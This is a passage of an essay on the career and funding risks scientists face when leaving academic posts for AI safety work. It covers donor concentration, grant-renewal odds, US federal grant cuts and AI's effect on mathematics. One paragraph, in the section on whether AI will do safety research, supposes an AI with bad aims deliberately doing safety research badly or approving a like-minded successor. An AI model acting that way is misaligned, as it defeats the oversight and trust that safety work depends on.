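Manifund's figures add up to about $570 million in donations for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice because funders give to one another, and the 2026 total also includes money that donors hope to give. The largest new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026, but by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants or opened applications for them.

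On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the money in 2025 and will provide about 54% in 2026. Its share has fallen only because other donors' funding is growing even faster than its own. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. AI's fame had not yet brought in much money from newly interested donors.

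The funders also share donors. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Tallinn is paying the rest. Both are also backing Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors choose grants together. A nonprofit with money from all three sources could therefore lose most of it if Moskovitz stopped giving.

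Coefficient Giving has tried to reduce its dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed more than $200 million from other donors that year, over twice as much as in 2024. Its total giving across all causes was more than $1 billion, so the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, probably still supplied most of the money.

Much of the new money is exposed to the same risk. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the value of OpenAI, and many people in the field expect large donations from employees of AI companies, who hold most of their wealth in shares. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. If AI companies lost most of their value, these donors would all lose money at once, as FTX and Meta's shareholders did in 2022. The companies might also cut their own safety teams at the same time.

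### Donors who change their priorities

A funder with plenty of money can also withdraw from a subject. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped supporting several areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving. It also declined to fund research on whether digital minds could have moral standing. Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees for the surprise and called the field's reliance on one donor a structural risk. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds, but a researcher could have used up her savings or left the subject by then.

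The Long-Term Future Fund closed with about $3.7 million left. It closed partly because of legal complications, but its lead manager explained that its managers also had other projects they considered more useful. Most of the remaining money went to existing applicants and similar projects. The fund handled its closure much better than FTX did, but a grantee who had hoped to renew in 2027 would still have to persuade people who did not know her work.

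Coefficient Giving's career grants, which could pay for a professor's one-year sabbatical, also moved in September 2026 to BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people for AI safety work. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot money to continue the programme. BlueDot's career transition grants go up to $200,000 and take 12 days on average to decide, according to Manifund. They are for people switching to full-time work in AI safety or biosecurity, so a professor who plans to return after a year should check whether she qualifies.

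Other changes in 2026 came with less warning. The Future of Life Institute paused its doctoral fellowship while it reconsidered the programme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation to fund one researcher three days after announcing it, because of public statements he had made. It had already paid him a smaller early grant. Academic grants carry some of these risks too, but a university contract normally protects a professor better if a funder objects to something she has said.

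### Jobs at companies, institutes and nonprofits

A salaried job at an AI company removes the need to apply for grants, but the company can end a research programme at any time. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and gave it four years to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In December 2023 it also offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers for related work.

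OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to new products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He joined Anthropic the same month to continue similar research. In October 2024, OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very powerful AI.

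OpenAI also disbanded a small team called Mission Alignment in February 2026, less than 18 months after creating it. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist, and the other members took different roles there.

After each of these decisions, most of the people who stayed were still paid, and OpenAI still employs safety researchers. But a scientist who had given up a lab to pursue a particular question could find that nobody at the company wanted her to work on it any more. Leike, who had led one of the best-known teams in the field, quickly found somewhere to continue. A biologist who had spent her first ten months learning machine learning would have had much less to offer another employer.

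Governments have changed direction too. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security. A few months later the United States renamed its safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both continued to test advanced models, but a scientist who joined because a government was interested in her subject could find that a later government did not share that interest.

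At a nonprofit, job security depends on how long the current grants last and who made them. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These sums would be very large for a university lab, but they last no longer than an ordinary academic grant. If organisations get most of their budgets from the same donor, hundreds of jobs can depend on the judgement of a few people.

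Some research nonprofits have several funders. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. Having several funders is safer than relying on one, but two of these three now draw on Moskovitz's money. Before resigning from a university, a scientist can better judge the risk by asking a prospective employer how many months it could operate without new donations and where its funders get their money.

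### The chance of several renewals in a row

Even if a grant is likely to be renewed each year, it may be unlikely to last for a whole project. Suppose a scientist receives a one-year grant with an 80% chance of renewal each time. She needs five renewals to work for six years. If each decision is independent, her chance of getting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Her chance of getting the first three is about 51%.

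The 80% is an assumption, and a generous one for someone applying to a new funder. In 2026 Manifund's grantmaking.ai programme funded 33 of 581 applications, or about 6%. A grantee with good results should do much better than an unknown applicant, but she can't count on easily replacing a funder she loses.

If each grant lasted three years, she would need only one renewal to reach the end of year six. With the same 80% chance per decision, her chance of getting there would rise from 33% to 80%. A scientist negotiating with a donor might therefore prefer three years at a modest salary to one year at a high one.

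She could also look for a second funder. Suppose each funder has an 80% chance of supporting her in any year, and either could pay for everything. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both refuse in a given year is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Her chance of continuous funding through all five decisions is then 0.96⁵, or about 82%.

If a common shock makes both funders refuse in 10% of years, each must say yes in about 89% of the other years to keep its overall rate of 80%, because 0.9 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8. In those other years, both refuse only about 1.2% of the time. Her chance of support from at least one funder is therefore 0.9 × 0.988, or about 89% a year, and her chance of getting support at all five yearly decisions is about 55%.

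| Chance of a common shock each year | One funder | Two funders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 82% |
| 10% | 33% | 55% |
| 15% | 33% | 44% |
| 20% | 33% | 33% |

In the last row, common shocks cause every refusal, so the second funder makes no difference. Two funders with the same main donor may be close to this case if that donor loses money, and further from it if refusals usually happen because one grantmaker dislikes the proposal.

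Savings can protect her as much as another funder would. If she has saved a year's living expenses, she can apply again after a refusal. Her chance of getting through five decisions with no more than one refusal is about 74%, assuming the gap in funding doesn't make the next decision harder. That assumption would have failed for many people in 2022, when the standard for grants rose just after they lost their funding. A professor on leave can also fall back on her university salary when her leave ends.

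### Whether growth protects individual researchers

People who consider these worries out of date can point out that the field survived FTX's collapse and is now far larger. Timaeus, the nonprofit that Daniel Murfet left Melbourne to join, began in 2023 with $143,000 from four people giving away money through Manifund. It later merged into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation with a $160 million grant, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Someone who had turned Timaeus down because it had too little money would have missed one of the field's major successes.

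Coefficient Giving also makes decisions faster than it used to. It approved MAISI's initial grant 12 days after the first conversation, and it is encouraging existing grantees to plan larger budgets and higher salaries. It considers its staff's time the main limit on what it can achieve, and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. These conditions give a researcher whose employer closes a better chance of finding another one nearby.

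This protects her, but how much depends on her skills. An experienced machine-learning engineer could probably move between safety organisations quite easily. A cell biologist who has spent two years on the risks of biological AI models may have only a handful of possible employers, and they may share a funder. Growth in grants for interpretability research would help the biologist very little.

Most of the new money also goes to organisations. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists 189 grants for 2025, averaging about $1.7 million, and 75 for 2026, averaging $3.2 million. The 2026 list is incomplete and leaves out the grant to Resolution. Funders that accept general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, which is 8% of the total in Manifund's figures. An independent researcher can benefit from the rest mainly by getting a job at an organisation that receives it.

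Smaller grants have become easier to find again since the Long-Term Future Fund's decline. BlueDot made 95 career transition grants between May and the end of October 2026, worth about $59,000 on average. A Berlin foundation launched a fund in September that will support people at any career stage, with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. But BlueDot also relies heavily on Coefficient Giving, so a scientist with grants from both does not have two independent sources of funding.

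Nobody knows how long the growth will continue. EA Funds is betting that a lot of philanthropic money will arrive soon, while Coefficient Giving expects more but is unsure how much or when. Funders are spending so quickly partly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. If it takes much longer, the field will need funding in years that some donors did not plan for.

Karnofsky calculated in 2023 that if investments earn 5% a year after inflation, a donor who spends 8% of the original capital every year will run out of money in about 20 years. A donor who spends 16% will run out in less than eight. A scientist who joins at 45 and hopes to work until 65 could therefore still need funding after a fast-spending donor's money is gone.

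The danger is greatest for someone who has resigned. The cell biologist would have to find a new employer, and after a common shock she would compete with many other people who lost their funding in the same month.

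## How secure the post left behind is

A university post in the United States has been a less secure alternative to an AI safety job since early 2025, when the Trump administration began cancelling research grants and slowing the award of new ones. A tenured professor rarely loses her salary this way, but she may lose the money that pays for her lab. Mathematicians have a second worry, because AI can now do much of what they trained for.

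### Grants for biology and medicine

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, supplied about 56% of federal research money at universities in 2023. Its grants used to be very safe once won. NIH ended fewer than six early between 2012 and January 2025, according to a Supreme Court justice cited in the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). By 10 April 2026, its parent department had terminated 1,392 NIH grants, with $539 million still unspent. Researchers got back many other grants that the administration had ended or paused.

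Those 1,392 terminations equal only about 2% of the grants that NIH awards in a year. Far more labs suffered from the shortage of new awards. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) gives these figures for research project grants, the main kind that supports a lab, in fiscal years ending on 30 September:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 51,883 | 55,418 | 62,592 |
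| New or renewed grants | 11,052 | 10,265 | 8,161 |
| Success rate | 21.3% | 18.5% | 13.0% |

If the cell biologist from the earlier example sent NIH three applications, each with an average and independent chance of success, she would have about a 46% chance of winning at least one grant at the 2024 rate and about a 34% chance at the 2025 rate. Experience gave little protection against this drop, since the share of established applicants who won a standard research grant fell from 27% to 20%, and the share of newer applicants fell by almost exactly as much, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a news item from an association of nurse leaders.

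NIH spent slightly more money in 2025 than in 2024, so a smaller budget does not explain the fall. One cause was that NIH, which used to pay for most grants one year at a time, paid for many more of them in full at the start. A funder with $100 million a year that makes four-year grants of $500,000 a year can start 50 grants annually if it pays yearly, spending $25 million on those and $75 million on the three earlier groups. If it switches entirely to paying in advance, each new grant costs $2 million, and in the first year it still owes $75 million on the old ones. It can therefore start only 12 grants that year, 25 in the second and 37 in the third, before returning to 50 in the fourth.

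The shortage in this example is temporary, but a scientist whose tenure file is due in the second year cannot wait for it to end. NIH has only partly switched to paying for grants in advance. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) estimates that NIH did so for 10% of new and renewed research project grants in 2024, 25% in 2025 and, after Congress limited the practice, 22% in 2026.

AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) also describes a partial recovery. The number of competitive grants of all types fell by 19% in 2025, but by the end of the 2026 fiscal year it was only 2% below the 2024 level. The money came very late, however. At the end of March 2026, after a government shutdown and slow restart, NIH had made 54% fewer of these awards than at the same point two years earlier. A professor who had to decide in April whether to keep her technician could not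 have known that the agency would nearly catch up by September.

Some early-career scientists have even benefited. *NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants, Launches Generation Discovery* (2026) reports that the number of early-stage researchers with major grants was 25% above the ten-year average. NIH counts researchers as early-stage only if they have not yet won a large grant of their own, so the cell biologist, who already has one, would probably not qualify.

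Many people have lost their jobs because of the disruption. In March 2026 the health news outlet STAT published a survey of nearly 1,000 researchers with NIH funding. *NIH Grant Success Rates Crater as Forward Funding Eats Into New Awards* (Almeida, 2026) reports that more than a quarter had laid off lab members and more than 40% had cancelled planned research. Two-thirds were advising students to look for careers outside academia. Researchers who had lost funding may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

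Universities could lose money too. In 2025, NIH tried to cap its payments for overheads, such as buildings and administration, at 15%, but courts have blocked the cap so far. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found the cap would cost most universities 15% to 20% of their annual NIH funding. A university that lost that much might cut posts as well as services.

### Physics, chemistry and the other sciences

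The National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports most other basic science, has had a worse year. It had awarded 6,200 grants by mid-September 2026, compared with 8,600 at the same time in 2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that (Quinn, 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*).

Congress had given NSF $8.8 billion. But the agency put about $1 billion of it into a central account that its ordinary programmes could not use (文, 2026, *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, drawing on reporting in Nature). An NSF employee said most of that money was for a programme on large challenges in subjects such as advanced materials and AI. NSF has also started paying for more grants in advance, with the same effect as at NIH.

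The losses vary greatly by subject. Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, compared the number of NSF grants in 2026 with the average for 2021 to 2024. Astronomy grants were down by half, materials research by more than 40%, and chemistry and mathematics by more than 30%, but physics by only about 13%. The social, behavioural and economic sciences had received about 11% of their usual number by August. Sociology and economics had received none, and AI was one of the few topics in that part of the NSF that had received any.

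A tenured theoretical physicist has fairly little reason to worry about these numbers, because he needs grants mainly for students and travel, and physics has lost less than neighbouring fields. Staying is much riskier for a chemist who has to pay five people from grants.

Congress may improve matters. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that the Senate's budget writers, unlike the House, proposed modest increases for NSF in November 2026. Widder (2026) argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that the agency has lost its standing with the White House, but that the congressional committees that oversee its budget have kept defending it. Their support has limits, since NSF made so few grants in 2026 even though Congress had already approved the money.

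The rules for federal grants may also change. The White House budget office has proposed new regulations, which Congress has paused until 11 December, when current government funding expires. In *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026*, Ngun (2026), who works for an advocacy group for scientists, writes that some agencies have already adopted parts of the proposal, including political review of awards and broader power to end projects. If the regulations take effect, a federal grant to an American professor will have some of the same weaknesses as one from a philanthropist.

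### David Corfield and the University of Kent

A permanent post can disappear as well. David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, spent twelve years on temporary contracts after his doctorate before he got a permanent job at the University of Kent in England. He held it for about seventeen years. In April 2024, he announced in *Moving On From Kent* (Corfield, 2024) that his job would end that July because the university was struggling financially and had decided to cut several programmes, including philosophy.

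Britain abolished tenure for new academic appointments in the late 1980s, so a British university can make a permanent lecturer redundant when it closes a programme. American tenure is stronger, but many universities' rules allow them to dismiss tenured professors when they close a department, even without a financial emergency.

That October Corfield added that he would spend the next year working on Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British government's research agency ARIA that seeks mathematical guarantees of how AI systems behave. He had long been interested in how category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, might apply to machine learning. He moved into AI safety after losing his post, so he did not give up a secure career for it. If he had resigned in 2023 to do the same work, he would have seemed to be giving up a job for life, but he would have lost only about one more year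 of employment.

Corfield also thought it was not a bad time to leave, because Kent was considerably reducing the research time of the staff who remained. A scientist who stays at a shrinking university may keep her salary but lose much of the freedom that made the job attractive. A professor's right to return from leave protects her only if her post still exists, and she may be in another city when the university decides which departments to close.

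Kent is only one university, and philosophy is easier to close than a subject with large laboratories and many students. A reader of Corfield's announcement quoted the university as wanting to support growth in business, psychology and biosciences, so a biologist there might have been safe. Before turning down an AI safety job because her current post seems more secure, a scientist can check whether her department is attracting students and whether the university is replacing people who retire.

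### Mathematics after the summer of 2026

AI has changed the outlook most in mathematics. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman predicted that AI would be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he had been turning away graduate students without a strong interest in AI because he feared that a conventional project begun now might prepare them for a career that no longer exists. A five-year doctorate begun in autumn 2026 would end in 2031, three years after the date he predicted.

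AI had improved very quickly by then. In 2025 it still struggled with competition problems for high-school students. In May 2026 OpenAI's system disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians widely considered the result good enough for a leading journal.

On 6 October OpenAI published a catalogue of 722 mathematical manuscripts produced with AI. A later version lists 719, which OpenAI sorts into 372 families of related results. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

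In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, asked its president to declare an AI emergency. Another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter, according to *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026). The signatories wrote that in three months the leading models had gone from roughly the level of a strong student to solving several open questions at the forefront of research. They were also extremely worried about what AI could do to humanity.

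The society held a meeting on mathematics in the age of AI on 29 October. About 300 people crowded into its London headquarters, and another 700 joined online. The organisers, Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford, wanted to find a constructive way forward. Some talks were about recent developments in number theory. Luckhurst found the audience serious but not entirely gloomy.

Tsimerman's forecast has until July 2028 to come true, and it looks more plausible now than when he made it. Even if he is right, universities may continue to employ mathematicians, because they need people to teach engineers, economists and programmers. A tenured mathematician could keep her job for many years after AI became better at proving theorems, though she might enjoy it less. Tsimerman has said that many people like mathematics mainly for the problem solving and may not want to continue without it.

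Younger mathematicians have more to lose. Hiring committees choose among them largely by the new results they have published, and in 2028 a committee may be unable to tell how much of that work was the applicant's and how much was AI's. Governments may also decide that they no longer need to pay people for research that AI can do cheaply. The academic career that a postdoc stays in mathematics to protect may already have lost much of its value.

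### Mathematicians who expect to adapt

Other leading mathematicians are more hopeful. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, sees AI as a powerful assistant that could extend what people can do, according to Quanta Magazine. Some institutions began preparing before the breakthroughs of 2026. *The NSF Mathematics Institutes* (Roberts, 2026) describes an October 2025 workshop where mathematicians spent a week translating the theory of partial differential equations into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. One of the two organisers was a new institute devoted to computer-aided reasoning.

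On 15 October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with the rise of AI. It will pay for workshops, conferences and other work on judging AI-produced results, and the two companies will provide AI tools and computing power. OpenAI's share is $5 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

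Proofs need to be checked. The day after OpenAI published its catalogue, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that had also undermined two dependent papers. But checking proofs may not support many careers for long, since Lean can do it automatically once a person or an AI system has translated the argument into Lean's language. People would still have to decide which results matter and explain them to others.

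Some mathematicians resent being offered this role. In a statement quoted in Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics said of the AI results, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The $15 million includes computing and other resources as well as cash, and it came in a year when NSF made over 30% fewer mathematics grants than usual.

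### Ken Ono's leave from Virginia

Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, worried about both AI and funding. He held a tenured, endowed chair and had supervised 35 doctoral students. In May 2025 he went to a meeting in Berkeley where mathematicians wrote research-level problems to test AI models. He arrived sceptical but found that a model could discuss his subject at a level a new graduate student might need months to reach.

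In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Ono says he was depressed for the next two months because a computer could reproduce so much of what he had spent thirty years learning. He then concluded that AI would take over the routine parts of research and leave mathematicians more time for the creative parts. He took leave from Virginia and moved to Silicon Valley to become the founding mathematician at Axiom Math, a startup run by his former student Carina Hong.

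Ono also feared that federal research funding would suffer as the Justice Department put pressure on universities, according to *Renowned Professor Ken Ono Taking Leave From Virginia*, the swimming website SwimSwam's summary of a Wall Street Journal article. (Ono had used mathematics to help Virginia's swimmers.) The two fears reinforced each other, since someone who has both has less reason to stay than someone who has only one. A professor who expects AI to take over much of her research might still stay if she had secure funding for her students, and one who expects to lose her grants might stay if she could work happily without them.

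Axiom develops AI that translates ordinary mathematical arguments into Lean and checks them, and it may eventually sell similar tools for checking computer code. It is not an AI safety organisation. Ono says his salary there is similar to his old one, and he also owns shares in the company, which investors valued at $1.6 billion in early 2026. A nonprofit safety institute could match the salary but has no shares to offer.

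He can return to Virginia if Axiom fails, and he continued to supervise his students there remotely. If AI transforms mathematics and the company succeeds, his shares could become very valuable. The startup needed his existing expertise, so he changed subject less than most scientists entering AI safety would. He told the Wall Street Journal that others would make similar moves.

### What applies to laboratory sciences

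A cell biologist cannot assume that AI will affect her field as it has affected mathematics. A mathematical argument can be written and checked entirely on a computer, but cells still take just as long to grow, and someone has to feed them by hand. However, AI has taken over some tasks in biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which Ono considers one of AI's great successes in science, predicts protein shapes that once took researchers months or years to work out in the lab.

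Better predictions could make experiments more valuable, because AI may suggest far more ideas than existing laboratories can test. Biologists who mainly analyse data or build models are probably more exposed to automation than those who run experiments. Robots may eventually do much of the lab work too, but a university would have to buy them and adapt its buildings, which takes longer than giving a mathematician access to a new AI model.

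For now, losing funding is the greater danger in a laboratory science. The NIH awarded 37 percent fewer new neuroscience-related grants in 2025 than its annual average over the previous nine years (Mesa, 2025). A neuroscientist who loses a grant may have to close an animal colony that took years to establish, while a mathematician can keep working on the same problem.

This shortage affects the neuroscience postdoc in the earlier example, whose salary ends in fourteen months. The supervisor may fail to renew the grant, and universities short of money may advertise fewer faculty jobs. The theoretical physicist has a safe salary and his research is cheap, but his calculations resemble the work that AI has learned to do in mathematics.

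### Whether AI will do safety research too

A scientist who leaves her field because AI threatens it has reason to ask whether AI also threatens her new job. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Much AI safety work consists of writing programs, testing models and analysing the results, all on computers. A biologist who switches from experiments on cells to experiments on language models may therefore move into work that is easier to automate.

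Mathematicians face this problem most directly. Tsimerman hopes mathematicians can prove that complex systems of AI agents will not behave in unintended ways. But if AI is better than people at mathematics by 2028, it should also be better at finding those proofs. AI can already suggest what to work on. Claude and GPT wrote the open problems on the Math for AI Safety hub.

People would still have to decide what a proof should guarantee. A theorem that an AI system never sends a forbidden command gives no protection against a dangerous command missing from the forbidden list. Safety research also carries a risk that number theory does not, because an AI system with bad aims could do the research badly on purpose or approve a successor that shares its aims. Companies and governments therefore have good reason to keep people involved who can judge the results.

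That work might need far fewer people than the field now employs, and employers would probably keep those with the most experience. A chemist who had spent two years learning machine learning would be in a weak position, especially if she had mainly learned to do things that AI now does faster. She could protect herself by choosing work that depends on her old expertise, such as judging whether an AI model's advice would really help someone make a dangerous chemical.

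People who expect AI to advance this quickly may not mind if the job ends in 2029, because they think safety research can make the most difference in the next two or three years. Someone who also needs an income until retirement has to think about what happens afterwards. If AI overtakes their research, a tenured professor can still be paid to teach, but an employee of a safety institute is paid only for research. A mathematician on leave would then be better off than one who had resigned, provided her department still had students.

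## Whether a return is realistic

A professor's right to return covers her post but not her grants, staff or research record. Some of these deteriorate within weeks and others over many years.

### What fades during an absence

A college can move quickly to replace a professor who resigns. Chris Tralie, a computer scientist at Ursinus College in Pennsylvania, resigned in 2025 right after earning tenure. When he explained his decision in *My Transition out of Academia*, the college was already looking for a replacement. Tralie was not moving into AI safety and did not want the job back, but a professor who changed her mind after a year would probably find her position filled. Tralie kept a connection with the college as a volunteer research fellow, which lets him work with a few students a year.

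A lab can start losing people as soon as its funding is in doubt. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied the R01, the NIH grant that biomedical scientists generally need to run an independent lab. An R01 usually comes up for renewal after four or five years. More than 20% of the R01s that NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018 had a gap of over 30 days between the old funding and the new. The researchers used tax records to compare people in these labs with people in similar labs whose funding arrived on time.

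In labs with only one R01, a gap made people 3 percentage points, or about 40%, more likely to have no job in the United States. The increase was 6.1 points for doctoral students and postdocs. The effect lasted at least five years, and about half of the people affected had left the country. Gaps did not affect professors' own jobs or people in labs with more than one R01. Gaps of over 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, so much of the harm seems to happen early. One lab head told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had already started another job when the renewal came through.

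Most people in these labs stayed, but their supervisors were still there and all of the grants were eventually renewed. A lab will probably lose many more people if its head is away for two years and its only large grant runs out during that time. The cell biologist from the earlier example is in this position unless her pending application succeeds.

Replacing the grant is slow. Even when an NIH application succeeds on the first try, the money typically arrives 8 to 20 months after the deadline. If the cell biologist applied on the day she came back from two years away, she would get the money 32 to 44 months after she left. At the 2025 success rate of 13%, she would need five applications for an even chance of winning a grant. She could apply while still on leave, but she would have few new results to show.

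Many fellowships also accept only people within a certain number of years of their doctorate, and NIH's early-stage investigator status normally ends ten years after it. Two years in AI safety count toward these limits just as two years in a lab would.

A scientist's reputation lasts longer. Two years after she leaves, specialists who admired her papers can still write her a strong letter. After six years, some will have retired and others won't know any of the work she has done since leaving. McDowell (1982), in *Obsolescence of knowledge and career publication profiles*, reported evidence that interrupting a career does more harm in some academic fields than in others.

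Neuroscience may be one of the harder fields to re-enter. For *Turning Points*, an older article in The Scientist, Kreeger interviewed Janet Joy, who had left a neuroscience job at the National Institute of Mental Health for the National Research Council. Seven years after leaving the lab, Joy did not think she could go back. She and others in her position believed they could return only as postdoctoral trainees, because they would need to refresh their knowledge.

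Skills can go out of date even if a researcher never leaves her field. Alexander Terenin, who turned down several assistant professor jobs in 2026 to leave academia, wrote in *The Road Less Traveled* (2026) that machine learning had changed almost beyond recognition since 2018 and that he planned to spend six months retraining, although he had worked in the field throughout. A scientist who learns machine learning for a job in AI safety will therefore have to keep learning it, while her knowledge of her old subject also ages.

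### Doctoral students whose supervisor leaves

When a supervisor moves to another university, her students can sometimes go too. The graduate school of St. Jude, a children's research hospital in Tennessee, lists several options in *PhD Advisor Relocation* (2026). A junior student can transfer to the supervisor's new institution, which decides how many credits to accept. A student who does not want to continue can leave with a master's degree after meeting its requirements. But AI companies and most safety nonprofits do not award doctorates, so a student whose supervisor joins one of them usually needs a new supervisor.

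Kikuchi and Nakajima (2017), in *Evaluating Professor Value-added*, studied students in a leading Japanese physics programme whose supervisors had retired, moved or died. These students usually stayed in the programme and continued their projects with a new supervisor, and on average the change had no significant effect on their research. However, the new supervisor's quality mattered a great deal. A supervisor one standard deviation better raised the number of first-author papers a doctoral student published in top journals by 0.64. A professor who wants to protect her students therefore has good reason to find them good replacements before she leaves.

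Students of the most eminent professors have the most trouble finding a good replacement. In 1933 and 1934 the Nazis dismissed about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors. In *Quality matters*, Waldinger (2010) used these dismissals to measure how a department's quality affected its doctoral students. A one-standard-deviation increase in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points. Times Higher Education reported that the students whose careers suffered most had worked with highly cited professors. Some departments lost several leading mathematicians at once, so the damage was far worse than one resignation would normally cause.

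Staying on part-time does not necessarily solve the problem. *Academic Entrepreneurship* examined professors in computer science, engineering and the life sciences at an elite American university between 2001 and 2017. When professors turned their attention to start-ups, their doctoral students published substantially less, both at first and in the long run, and were less likely to become professors and more likely to join consulting firms. This is a correlation, though the evidence pointed more to changes in the students' training than to differences in which students chose these professors.

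These studies compare different things, but together they suggest that a student may do better with a new full-time supervisor than with an old one who has little time. *What do you do when your advisor leaves?*, a student's account, describes a compromise with a second supervisor who moved away. In the first year after the move, emails went unanswered and the student was often frustrated. In the second year they agreed on a weekly phone call at a fixed time, which kept the student working through the final months. The student still warned others to expect a delay, and thought a supervisor's departure would end the degree for some people.

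### How many scientists come back

Researchers have counted the professors who leave for AI companies more carefully than those who return. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), 221 AI professors at North American universities accepted industry jobs between 2004 and 2018. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists 33 more departures in 2019, 28 of them by tenured professors. These figures don't show how many of the professors went back.

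A larger study, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), also had no separate group for people who left academia for industry and then returned. It traced 60,701 AI researchers through their publications. About 90% had worked only in academia and 3% only in industry, while 8% had moved from academia to industry.

In *Understanding career transitions of applied researchers to universities*, Chavez, Howoldt and colleagues (2024) used publication records to follow German researchers who worked in industry or at the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large public organisation for applied research. Few moved to universities, and those who did were most likely to move early in their careers, especially if they came from Fraunhofer. That is discouraging for a 45-year-old, although many older researchers may never have applied, because they preferred their jobs or salaries.

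About 20% of British university researchers had previously worked in industrial research, according to a 2018 study cited in an EdCentral article. But this includes people who spent two years at a drug company before their first academic job, which is very different from giving up a professorship and trying to regain one.

None of these studies focused on scientists who left another field for AI safety. The share who return, how long they stay away, what rank they return to and how much they publish afterwards are unknown. The German research may be too optimistic, because an engineer who moves from Fraunhofer to a university can keep the same subject, whereas a chemist returning from an AI safety institute has to explain a different kind of employer and of research.

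### How hiring committees judge the missing years

In *Moving from biotech to academia* (2025), a scientist who returned to academia describes returning as much harder than leaving. The scientist left in 2019, spent four years at a consulting firm and then joined Colossal Biosciences, a biotechnology company, before returning to the University of Virginia in August 2025 as a tenured associate professor and dean of research in its School of Data Science. A return with tenure after about six years is therefore possible.

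The writer had prepared for the return. At the consulting firm they published papers about their software, partly because the papers helped to win contracts. They worked with academics on a grant at one job and on research projects at the next, and they recommend teaching, serving on thesis committees and keeping an academic CV up to date. They warn that many search committees will overlook an applicant who has stopped publishing, even one who has managed large teams. They say they got the new job partly because of their industry experience, which this data science school valued but a cell biology department might value less.

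The German results fit this advice. Chavez and colleagues found that researchers who published more, and in better-known journals, were more likely to gain a university affiliation. Fraunhofer researchers who wrote papers with university colleagues were also more likely to gain one. Publishing probably helps, but people who hope to return also have more reason to publish, so some of the difference may come from their plans.

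A scientist in AI safety would find some of this advice hard to follow, because her results may be confidential or take a form that her old department cannot easily judge. She could protect her chances of returning by writing one paper a year in her old subject with a former colleague. If each paper took six weeks, it would use more than a tenth of her working time, and people who favour resigning want to avoid dividing their effort in this way.

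A strong enough reputation can make up for a very long absence. The chemist T.Y. Shen retired early from the drug company Merck in 1986, after 30 years there, and began a second career as an academic, according to Simon in The Scientist. But Shen had spent those years on drug research, which was directly relevant to his new job. A chemist who had spent 30 years testing language models would be changing fields again by returning to chemistry.

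### Aaronson, Duvenaud and Madry

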